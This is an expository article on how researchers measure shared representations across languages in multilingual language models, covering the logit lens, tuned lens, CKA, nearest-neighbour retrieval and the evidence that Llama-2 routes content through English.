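# Measuring shared representations in multilingual language models: the logit lens, the tuned lens, CKA and cross-lingual retrieval

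## What it can mean for two languages to share a representation

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages. The same weights process Finnish, Chinese and English, and researchers have proposed two main accounts of what happens inside the network when the same content arrives in different languages. In one, the model converts text into a common internal form that depends on the text's meaning and hardly at all on its language. In the other, the model passes through a pivot language, usually English, between input and output. Both accounts are claims about vectors, the long lists of numbers inside the network. Researchers study these vectors with lenses that turn them into words, indices that compare the geometry of two sets of vectors, tests that find which vectors lie nearest to a given one, and experiments that swap one vector for another.

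### The parts of a transformer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta often used in research on pivot languages, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each input token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of *d* numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. The smallest Llama-2 model has *d* = 4,096, and the largest has *d* = 8,192.

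These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama-2 and 80 in the largest. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text; in a model that generates text from left to right, these are the earlier positions only. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in:

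$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{attention}^{(l)} + \text{feed-forward}^{(l)}$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Papers also call a hidden state a "latent", "activation" or "representation". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the whole architecture in terms of this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Two properties of hidden states matter for measurement. First, a hidden state has *d* numbers at every layer, so an operation designed for the last layer can also be applied to a state from the tenth. Second, a hidden state combines information about the current token, its context, the language of the text and the next token in one vector, with nothing to mark which part is which.

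After the last layer the model turns the hidden state into a prediction. Final normalisation first brings the vector to a standard scale. In Llama-2 this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives it a length of √*d* before a learned rescaling of each entry. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of *d* numbers for each vocabulary token. The score for a token, its logit, is the dot product of its row with the state: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A token therefore scores highly when the state points in roughly the direction of its row. Softmax converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

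$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The logit lens, the tool behind most claims about English as a pivot, applies the model's final normalisation, unembedding matrix and softmax to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Softmax turns logits into probabilities. For example, if a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A hidden state belongs to one token, whereas many comparisons between languages concern sentences. A Finnish sentence of seven tokens and its English translation of eleven yield seven vectors and eleven, and there is no obvious way to pair them off. Mean pooling solves the problem by averaging the hidden states of all *T* tokens in a sentence:

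$$u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i$$

The alternative is to use the state of one special token. *KurdSTS* (2025), which builds sentence vectors for Kurdish, describes a classification token that some models place before the text and that training prepares to summarise it. This works when attention runs in both directions. In a left-to-right model, the first token has no access to the rest of the sentence, so researchers use the last one. *Pooling And Attention* (2024) describes the common practice of appending an end-of-sequence token and using its state. Mean pooling in such a model includes the states of early tokens, which the model computes from only the start of the sentence. The two methods can produce quite different vectors for the same sentence, so the choice between them affects any comparison between languages.

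### Five claims in one phrase

The phrase "shared representation" is used for at least five different claims, and a model can satisfy some of them while failing others. The background section of *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) cites three pieces of evidence for shared representations: models can apply in one language what they learned in another, Llama 2 reportedly uses English as a pivot, and neurons active for only one language sit mainly in the first and last layers. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) uses a related term, "language-agnostic", for states that encode content independently of language, so that similar concepts in different languages map to nearby states.

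In the most literal sense, two languages share a representation when translations lie at nearly the same point, so that the vectors for "the dog sleeps" and "le chien dort" are almost the same list of numbers. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high value means little by itself because the average similarity between vectors in these models can already be quite high, as Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024) warn in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, a survey of the field. They advise normalising by that average. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead count a sentence as close to its translation if the two are more similar than the sentence is to an unrelated one in the other language.

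Cross-lingual retrieval takes the vector for a word or sentence, finds the nearest vector in another language and counts how often that vector belongs to the translation. The test is stricter when the search also includes vectors from the original language. In the survey by Hämmerl and colleagues, weak alignment requires only that the translation be the nearest item in the other language. Strong alignment requires it to be nearer than the items in the word's own language as well. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) illustrates the difference with the French word "rapide". Weak alignment holds if "fast" is closer to it than "slow" or "cucumber", even if the French words "lent" (slow) and "concombre" (cucumber) are closer still. Two languages can therefore score high on weak alignment even if their vectors lie far apart, as *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual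 Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) points out. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses "weak alignment" differently, to mean that similarity rises with the degree of relatedness in meaning.

Translations can have vectors that are close together relative to the size of the whole space but still have different nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour depends on much smaller distances, which are hard to infer from closeness at the larger scale.

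A second claim is that the two languages' vectors form the same shape. The vectors for a thousand English sentences and for their French translations could form the same figure in different positions, like two copies of a street map on a table, one upside down and to the right of the other. Nearest-vector retrieval might then fail completely, while a similarity index such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) would give a perfect score. CKA compares the similarities among the English sentences with those among the French ones, and shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either set of vectors doesn't change the result.

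Researchers have to decide how much distortion still counts as "the same shape". *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which brought CKA into this field, argues that a similarity index should ignore rotation and uniform scaling but register other linear distortions. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, ignores every invertible linear map, so it would treat a street map stretched to twice its width as identical to the original. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) say that a measure should ignore exactly those transformations under which the researcher regards two sets of vectors as equivalent. Hämmerl and colleagues list reasons to expect that the shapes will not match perfectly: concepts without exact translations, structural differences between languages, and training texts that differ in subject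 and quantity.

A weaker claim is that each item has the same neighbours in both languages. Neighbours can match even when the overall shape does not, just as an underground railway diagram preserves which stations are next to each other on a line but badly distorts the distances between them. The mutual kNN score measures how well the neighbours match. Suppose the five nearest English neighbours of "dog" are cat, puppy, wolf, horse and fox, and the five nearest French neighbours of "chien" are the words for cat, puppy, wolf, cow and sheep. Three of the five match, so this word scores 0.6. The score for the two languages is the average over all words. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. Here that is three out of seven, or 0.43. Neither version accounts for the order of the neighbours.

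Some claims of sharing are about the words decoded from hidden states. Whatever the input language, the logit lens may decode a hidden state as words of one particular language, and so may a fitted lens, which first transforms the state with a map estimated from a body of text. But two hidden states can decode to the same top-ranked English word and still differ widely in directions that have little effect on the scores, including directions that carry context for later layers. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) note in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* that a state can also lie in the region typical of one language without decoding as that language.

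The last claim is that the model can use a state from one language in place of a state from another and still behave the same way. Activation patching tests this. In one experiment, *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) takes a hidden state from a prompt that asks for the Italian translation of a German word, inserts it into a prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of a French word for a different concept, and measures the probability the model gives each concept in each language. Interchangeable states need not be similar overall, because they only have to match in the features that later layers use. A small difference in those features can also stop two very similar states from being interchangeable.

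Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two whole networks give different outputs, their internal states must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer accounts for the difference. But networks with the same outputs may have very different internal states. This explains why a classifier trained on English examples can work on Finnish ones even when the English and Finnish vectors are not very similar. Hämmerl and colleagues conjecture that for any task some linear projection of the states shrinks the part that identifies the language and emphasises the part the task needs. A classifier that finds this projection can transfer between languages, and cosine similarity over the full vectors would not reveal this.

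### Common code and pivot language

Pivot languages and common codes are both older ideas than neural networks. Translating directly between every pair of ten languages takes ninety one-way systems, but translating through one of the ten as a pivot takes eighteen. Engineers of early machine translation also designed common codes called interlinguas, which were artificial representations of meaning that belonged to no natural language. Each language needed one program to write the representation and another to read it.

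A common code privileges no language, so a description of how the model handles Chinese and English stays true if the two names are swapped. With an English pivot it does not, because Chinese text passes through something English but English text does not pass through something Chinese. Wu and colleagues state the two ideas as separate conditions. The first is that translations are closer to each other than unrelated sentences are. The second is that the shared space is "anchored" in the language that dominates the training data. In their example, the state for a Chinese phrase meaning "this paper is so hard to" should lie closer to the output vector of the English word "write" than to that of its Chinese equivalent. A model that met only the first condition would have a common code without a pivot.

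A common code can still carry information about the language of the text. One of the stricter tests in the survey by Hämmerl and colleagues is to train a classifier to identify the language from the vectors and count its failure as evidence of neutrality. They object that a vector can contain both neutral and language-specific parts, and that some language-specific information is necessary. A model that is to answer in Finnish, for example, has to keep track of the output language somewhere. In practice, then, a claim of common code applies to part of the hidden state or to some of the layers.

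"Pivot" has two meanings. On the lexical reading, the model in effect translates the input into English words and continues from those, losing whatever they don't express. For example, French and German both distinguish knowing a fact ("savoir", "wissen") from knowing a person ("connaître", "kennen"), but going from French to German through the English word "know" alone loses that distinction. On the semantic reading, the intermediate state is a concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English word for it than to the words in other languages, and it can preserve the distinction. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, favor the semantic reading for Llama-2 and conclude that English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

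"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses a toy picture in three dimensions to explain how a language-neutral state could still decode to English words. One axis stands for language, another for the concept, and a third for everything else the model has to keep. English token vectors extend further along the concept axis than Chinese ones because so much of the training data is English. A state with a strong concept component and no language component would therefore still give English words the higher score. The logit lens returns the same English word whether the model pivots through English itself or through language-neutral concepts that lie closer to English words, so it can't distinguish the two without further evidence.

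### Why the choice of tool is part of the finding

Bayazit and colleagues treat the latent language of a hidden state as an unobserved variable *Z*. Given a hidden state *h*, a tool produces an estimate *q*(ℓ) of the probability that *Z* is language ℓ, but there is no true value to check it against. They sort the tools into two families. Decoding-based tools, such as the logit lens, estimate the language from the words that the state yields at the output. Representation-based tools estimate it from the state's position relative to clusters of states from known languages.

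Each family of methods makes an assumption that can fail. Decoding assumes that the unembedding matrix, which training fits to the last layer, remains meaningful when applied to an earlier one. Clustering assumes that the clusters reflect language and not something that tends to accompany it, such as script, subject matter or how words are split into tokens. The form of the estimate also matters. Bayazit and colleagues spread a total probability of one over a fixed list of candidate languages, so their estimate cannot show that a state belongs to none of them. Wendler and colleagues instead record the probability of the expected word in English and in Chinese, and both can be close to zero.

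The geometric measures also differ in what they ignore. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, CKA ignores the position and orientation of a whole set of vectors, and a neighbour score uses only the ranking of distances. English and French can "share a representation" in the sense of having a high CKA without any French sentence lying near its English translation, because moving all the French vectors together to the far side of the space would not change the CKA.

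## The logit lens and the case for English as a pivot

The logit lens decodes a hidden state from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about OpenAI's GPT-2 language models. In 2024, the logit lens supplied the main evidence that Llama-2 passes through English.

### Why a state can be decoded early

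Let $h^{(l)}$ be the hidden state after layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, and let $r^{(j)}$ be everything that layer $j$ adds to it. Each layer only adds to the running sum, so the final state splits into two parts:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{L} r^{(j)}$$

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $U$ is a linear operation, so the scores split in the same way. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment,

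$$U h^{(L)} = U h^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{L} U r^{(j)}$$

The term $U h^{(l)}$ holds the scores the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens takes this term, with the normalisation and the softmax put back:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\left(U \cdot \text{norm}(h^{(l)})\right)$$

Suppose a model is translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, and its state after layer 20 gives "flower" a logit of 4 and the Chinese character 花 a logit of 2. The later layers add −1 to "flower" and +5 to 花, for final logits of 3 and 7. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "flower" would be 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.02 at the end. The lens would therefore return "flower" at layer 20, although the model finally answers correctly in Chinese.

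Normalisation complicates this a little, because the lens scales the layer-20 state by its own size, whereas the model scales the final sum by the size of the sum. The difference multiplies all the logits by a common factor, which makes the probabilities sharper or flatter without changing the order of the tokens, so the lens's rankings are more reliable than its probabilities.

The word the logit lens decodes is always a guess at the next token, not a translation of the word the model has just read.

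On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the distributions from intermediate layers made intuitive sense as predictions. The additive structure makes this plausible, since whatever a layer adds to the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it. But training never scores the middle layers on their own predictions, so they need not encode a prediction in the form the last layer uses. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for GPT-Neo or for BLOOM, a large multilingual model.

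### Llama-2 and the detour through English

Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to all three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). English makes up 89.7% of the two trillion tokens in its training corpus. German makes up only 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%, but that is still 3.4 billion and 2.6 billion tokens.

The lens returns tokens, and a token doesn't always have a language. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues got around this by writing prompts with one obvious next word and then looking only at that word and its English equivalent. They used three kinds of prompt:

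- In the translation task, the model sees four words with their translations, say from French to Chinese, and then a fifth word without one.
- In the repetition task, the prompt has the same layout, but both words in each pair are the same Chinese word, so the model only has to copy.
- The cloze task gives a definition with a blank, such as a sentence about the thing people use to play soccer and basketball, for which the answer is "ball". Two solved examples come before it. GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and the researchers translated them with DeepL.

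For Chinese, they searched the vocabulary and found 139 words, mostly nouns, that take a single token in both Chinese and English. They translated these into German, French and Russian and removed any word that begins with the same token as its English counterpart, such as "photographier", which shares "photo" with "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

Many of these words take several tokens, so the researchers needed a rule for what counts as the answer. They added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word:

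$$P(\text{lang}=\ell \mid h) = \sum_{t \in \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(x_{n+1}=t \mid h)$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the correct word in language $\ell$, and $\text{Start}(w_\ell)$ is the set of its possible first tokens. For "flower" the set includes "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian it also includes tokens for raw bytes of a character. Some of these tokens can also begin other words, since "f" can begin "fish" and many Chinese characters share a first byte.

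All three sizes of Llama-2 show the same pattern on the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent has any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rises sharply around the middle layers and falls again, while the Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes it and spikes in the last five layers. When the model translates from German, French or Russian, the source-language word stays at zero throughout, and the intermediate word is English even though the prompt contains no English.

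Wendler and colleagues divide the largest model's 80 layers into three phases for translation into Chinese. Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, it can't exceed about 15 bits, and it is close to zero when one token has almost all the probability.

| Layers of Llama-2 70B | Entropy of the lens distribution | Token energy | Language with the higher probability |
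|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, nearly uniform | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Token energy is their measure of how much of a hidden state the lens can see. A logit is a dot product, so any part of the state at right angles to all the token rows of $U$ contributes nothing to the scores, though later layers may still use it. In Llama-2 the token rows do in fact span the whole space, but they fill it very unevenly: a quarter of the principal components carry half of the variance. Wendler and colleagues therefore ask how strongly a state lines up with the vocabulary on average. They take the squared cosine between the state and each token row and average over all $v$ tokens. They then divide by the same average taken between the token rows themselves:

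$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert^2 / \lVert h \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top \rVert_F^2}$$

$\hat{U}$ is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length one, and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. An energy of 100% would mean the state is aligned with the vocabulary as well as a typical token is. The measured energy is about 20% until layer 70.

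So between layers 41 and 70 the lens assigns high probability to English words, even though the states are only weakly related to words. This can happen because the vectors are long enough to turn a slight tilt towards English into a large difference in probability. In the 70B model a normalised state has length √8,192, or about 90, and a token row has length 1.52 on average, so a logit is about 137 times the cosine between them. If the cosine for "flower" is only 0.05 higher than for its Chinese equivalent, its logit is about 7 higher, which makes it roughly a thousand times more probable.

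This is why Wendler and colleagues call the pivot semantic and not purely lexical. On their account, most of the state in the middle layers holds context, the target language and other material that the lens can't decode. Token energy supports the claim that the state contains much besides an English word, but it doesn't show that the rest is a language-neutral concept. They concede that they have limited understanding of such a concept space's structure.

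Wendler and colleagues also plot the path of the hidden states in two dimensions. The path passes through a cluster of English tokens before it reaches a Chinese cluster. The distances in the plot are negative logarithms of lens probabilities, so the plot doesn't independently confirm the lens results.

In the repetition task, English still comes first for most languages, though by a smaller margin, while the correct Chinese word rises alongside English or even ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation is responsible. All their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words, and the model may rely less on English when a word has its own token. Their extra test on Estonian is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Only one of their 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet when Llama-2 7B copies Estonian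 words, Estonian overtakes English in the middle layers, much as Chinese does.

In translation, Estonian follows the usual pattern, with the lens decoding English first and Estonian last. On the Estonian cloze task, the model never succeeds at the last layer, but in the middle layers the English version of the correct answer has a probability slightly above zero. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, gave results in Chinese that matched those for Llama-2.

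### Which words pass through English

Because single nouns in rigid prompts are a narrow sample of what a model does, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the lens to free text in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They studied four models and list the number of languages each developer trained for: Aya-23-35B (23), Llama-3.1-70B (eight), Mixtral-8x22B (five) and Gemma-2-27B (English only). Each model generated 720 sentences in response to open-ended prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin.

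For each word a model produced, they collected the English words that the lens decoded at that position and asked GPT-4o whether any of them matched. GPT-4o scored an exact translation 5, a close synonym 4 and looser relations lower. They counted a word as routed through English if it scored 4 or more, and checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand.

When Llama-3.1 writes a French sentence about a boat sailing on a lake, the lens decodes English words before the model produces "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but not before "du" or "le". Across the whole sample, the lens often decoded English words before nouns and verbs, but rarely before prepositions and articles in Aya and Llama. In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own fruit, "growing" appeared in the middle layers several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb "kweken". Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that the model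 plans words ahead in English.

The share of generated words that pass through English depends on the model. For Mandarin, it was 71% in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. The share falls as the number of training languages rises, which Schut and colleagues offer as one explanation. This doesn't account for the gap between Mixtral and Llama, since French and German are well represented in the training of both. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models route more words through English, but Mixtral-8x22B has about twice as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B and is smaller only if one counts the parameters used for each token.

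The percentages are probably better for comparing models than as absolute amounts. A word needs only one match in a list of decoded candidates, and the sample lists in the instructions to GPT-4o have eleven to fourteen entries each, including several stray fragments. In one sample, "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). Some matches are also words with the same spelling in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, and Schut and colleagues mark these separately because the lens output doesn't show which language they belong to. The count also includes only English, so it would miss a Mandarin word that the lens decoded as German on its way to the output.

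### Models with a different diet

If English dominates the middle layers because it dominates the training data, the lens should give a different reading for a model trained on a different mix of languages. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama-2's training data was 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese. When Zhong and colleagues say a model "thinks" in a language, they mean only that the language gets the higher probabilities when the lens decodes the model's middle layers.

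They used 166 words with equivalents in Japanese, Chinese, French and English, choosing pairs whose Japanese and Chinese forms use different characters. Instead of summing over possible first tokens, they computed the probability of the whole word at each layer. They took the lens probability of its first token, fed that token to the model, took the probability of the second, and multiplied:

$$P^{(i)}(w) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

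This is stricter than the rule Wendler and colleagues used, because a word of two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each scores only 0.36.

When the output was Japanese, the middle layers of Llama-2 showed English, those of Swallow showed both languages with English stronger, and those of LLM-jp showed almost no English on the repetition and cloze tasks. Zhong and colleagues then tested languages that neither Japanese model had seen much of. In LLM-jp, Japanese was much stronger than English when the output was Chinese, but English was stronger when the output was French. A strict English pivot would not change with the output language. Swallow did not follow this pattern in translation between French and Chinese, where Japanese was stronger when French was the target. Zhong and colleagues could only speculate that stray word pairs in its training data were the cause.

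A later study by much the same team, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covered eight specialised models, two each for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. One model in each pair was built from an English-centred model, and the other was trained from scratch on a balanced mix of languages. On cloze tasks in the specialised language, most of the models built from English-centred ones relied mainly on English. The balanced models relied mainly on their own language, except that the French model Lucie-7B sometimes gave English words the higher probability. Zhong, Liu and colleagues attribute this to words that English and French share. They also note that GPT-4 translated the Arabic items and that they could verify the translations only to a limited extent.

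They also wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, and asked each one about "our country" without naming it. When they asked Llama-2 in Japanese for the official language of "our country", the lens showed "English" in the middle layers, and the model also gave "English" as its final answer. Swallow and LLM-jp reached "Japanese" early and kept it. The result matters because "English" is a different answer from "Japanese", not a translation of it. It is still ambiguous, because a model trained mostly on American text could favour American facts whether or not it uses English as a pivot.

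In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared Aya-23-8B with Llama 3.1-8B, for which only about 8% of the training tokens were multilingual, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama 2 model further trained on Chinese. They tested the models on 54 word-translation tasks among 13 languages and counted synonyms as correct. They applied a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

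When the models translated from English to Chinese, Llama's middle layers decoded almost entirely as English, and Chinese-LLaMA's mostly as Chinese. Aya's layers 20 to 27 assigned probability to several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Trinley and colleagues interpret this as Aya drawing on related languages. Shared characters could also contribute, although the dataset keeps overlap between languages low.

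Trinley and colleagues measured the area under each language's probability curve across all the tasks and tested whether it differed between the models, correcting for the number of tests. By their count, Aya differed significantly from Llama in eight of the thirteen languages, though they name only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. A significant difference in the Russian curve shows that the two models treat Russian differently, but it doesn't show that Aya uses Russian as an intermediate language. English still had significantly higher probabilities than the other languages in Aya, and they regard their hypothesis that Aya uses several languages at once as only partly confirmed.

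Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026, *LINGUAMAP*) compared Qwen-3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B on prompts in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They rebuilt whole words from the tokens that the lens decoded at each layer and ran an automatic language identifier on every word, which removes the need for a known answer. Qwen's early and middle layers leaned towards English, and BLOOM's did not. But Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM. A language identifier spreads its probability over a set of languages even when the input is noise, so the absence of English in BLOOM may be due more to the lens than to the model.

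### An English-centred pathway in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, asked whether such models settle on an answer before they write it down, and whether they do so in the same way in every language. They tested three Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and on a harder set from a mathematics competition. They forced each model to reason in the language of the question, cut off its reasoning at various points and asked for the answer immediately.

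On the school problems, the models were often right before the answer appeared in their visible reasoning. Liu and colleagues score this by averaging accuracy over all cut-off points, giving less weight to correct answers already present in that reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 32B model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On the competition problems, the English score fell to 0.06.

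They then applied the logit lens and recorded how highly the first token of the correct answer ranked at each layer. For a given model, the curves had nearly the same shape in all 11 languages. The answers are numbers, written with the same digits in every language, so there is no separate English answer for the lens to detect. The curves therefore support the idea that a model follows a common sequence of steps across languages, but they are not evidence for or against English as a pivot.

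The "English-centered" conclusion comes from a different tool, cosine similarity, which Liu and colleagues used to compare the hidden state at the end of the reasoning with the state for the same problem in English. German, Chinese and Russian states were closer to English than Japanese or Telugu states were. German states were about as close to English on problems the model got wrong, so a shared correct answer can't explain the similarity. Swahili states were further from English and relatively closer to the other languages.

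To show that English is special, Liu and colleagues compare a language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages. That average includes Swahili and Telugu, which the models handle badly. German could be closer to English than to this average and still be just as close to French or Spanish, in which case the well-trained languages would form a group where English has no special position. Liu and colleagues also note that some of the pattern may come from languages being related.

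### From the highest score to a working language

Schut and colleagues state the pivot hypothesis most strongly. They argue that multilingual models "make key decisions in a representation space closest to English", whatever the input and output languages, and then express the result in the target language. The strongest case for this combines results from several studies, which chance or a quirk of one prompt format would not produce together. In Llama-2, the logit lens shows the correct English word even when the prompt contains no English, and it shows no trace of the source language. The pattern recurs in Mistral, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma, and in running text as well as single words. It weakens in models trained on more languages or on more Japanese, as one would expect if the training mix caused it.

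Several inferences still separate "English tokens score highest" from "the model works in English":

1. Scores from the last layer's matrix have to be meaningful in the middle layers. For BLOOM and GPT-Neo they apparently are not. For Llama-2 the evidence is that the decoded words fit the context, which is good evidence that something real is there but doesn't rule out a distortion in favour of one language.

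2. The English advantage has to come from the hidden state and not from the vocabulary or the scoring rule. English words are more often single tokens, and some are also French or Dutch words.

3. What the lens decodes has to represent the state as a whole. With token energy around 20%, most of what the middle layers of Llama-2 hold is outside its view.

4. The state has to contain English and not just lie nearer to English than to the alternatives. This is the step from the semantic pivot to the lexical one, and Wendler and colleagues don't take it.

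5. Later layers have to use the English-like component. The lens observes and changes nothing, so it would return "flower" even if that component were an idle by-product. Schut and colleagues rely on a separate experiment for this step, in which vectors computed from English sentences steered the models' output better than vectors from the target language.

6. What holds for nouns has to hold for the rest of language. Schut and colleagues found that articles and prepositions mostly don't pass through English, so even on their account the model would choose its content words in English and handle much of the grammar in the language it is writing.

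## Why a logit lens reading can favour English by itself

A logit depends on the token's row in the unembedding matrix as well as on the hidden state. If the logit lens gives "flower" a higher score than "fleur" in a middle layer, the state may lean towards English, or the row for "flower" may score highly with many states. The way the tokeniser splits words can also give "flower" an advantage. The lens also skips the later layers, whose contribution may differ systematically between languages.

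### Tokens that score well on any input

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues asked whether the lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. They took a large sample of text and averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary token over all positions, which gives a distribution $q_l$ for layer $l$. Averaging the model's final probabilities in the same way gives a distribution $p$. They call the lens unbiased if the two agree, so that every token gets as much probability overall from the lens as from the finished model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they disagree:

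$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

The marginal bias compares the lens's average probabilities over a text with the model's average final probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the lens is right at any particular position. In an invented example, the vocabulary has two words, "flower" and "fleur", and the model's final probabilities average 50% for each. If the lens at layer 20 averages 90% for "flower" and 10% for "fleur", the marginal bias is 0.74 bits.

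Belrose and colleagues found a marginal bias of around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At 4 bits, the lens gives a token 16 times less probability than the model's final output does, as a geometric average, and at 5 bits 32 times less. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are only 0.0068 bits apart, although the models differ 75-fold in size. GPT-Neo is a hard case for the lens, even with an extension that nostalgebraist devised for this model family. Belrose and colleagues used this extension, which passes each state through the model's last layer before decoding it. Their result therefore shows how large the bias can get, but the same figure can't be assumed for Llama-2.

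One likely source of the bias is that the lens treats everything the later layers would add as zero. Write $r$ for what they add at one position, $\bar{r}$ for its average over many positions, and $w_v$ for the row of token $v$. Leaving normalisation aside, the token's final score has three parts:

$$w_v \cdot h^{(L)} = w_v \cdot h^{(l)} + w_v \cdot \bar{r} + w_v \cdot (r - \bar{r})$$

The lens keeps only the first part. The second part is an average that is the same at every position, so leaving it out raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others by a fixed amount on every input. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a network may come to rely on this average as a constant offset, which would make zero an arbitrary replacement for it.

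On Chinese prompts, the later layers of Llama-2 raise the probability of the right Chinese word and lower that of its English equivalent. Part of that change may be the same on every Chinese prompt, and a lens that leaves it out will favour English. But a model that really passed through English would show the same average change, because its later layers would have to move every state from English to Chinese. Marginal bias counts any systematic departure from the final output as bias, even if it arises because the model passes through English. A large marginal bias is therefore a reason to distrust the lens's probabilities, but it isn't evidence against an English pivot.

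The bias also undermines reading the lens as a record of the model revising its prediction from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational forecaster's forecasts should not move in a direction that others can predict. Someone who knew which tokens the lens underrates at layer 10 could bet on those tokens and win on average. If English words lose probability between layer 60 and layer 80 on nearly every Chinese prompt, that drop is predictable, and new evidence in the later layers is a poor explanation for it.

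### How frequency shapes the unembedding matrix

The rows of the unembedding matrix are themselves a product of training, and training treats common and rare tokens differently. Consider one position in the training text where the correct next token is $y$. Under plain gradient descent, a single step changes the row of every token $v$ by

$$\Delta w_v = \eta\,\left(\mathbb{1}[v=y] - p_v\right) h$$

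Here $h$ is the last layer's hidden state after normalisation, $p_v$ is the probability the model gave to $v$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's row moves towards $h$, and every other row moves away from it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the rows of many tokens drift along shared directions as a result.

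Training often pulls a common token's row in the unembedding matrix toward hidden states where that token was the right answer. A rare token's row changes mostly through small pushes away from unrelated states. Llama-2's training data holds nearly 700 times as much English as Chinese, so one would expect English rows to be better matched to the concepts their words express, and perhaps longer.

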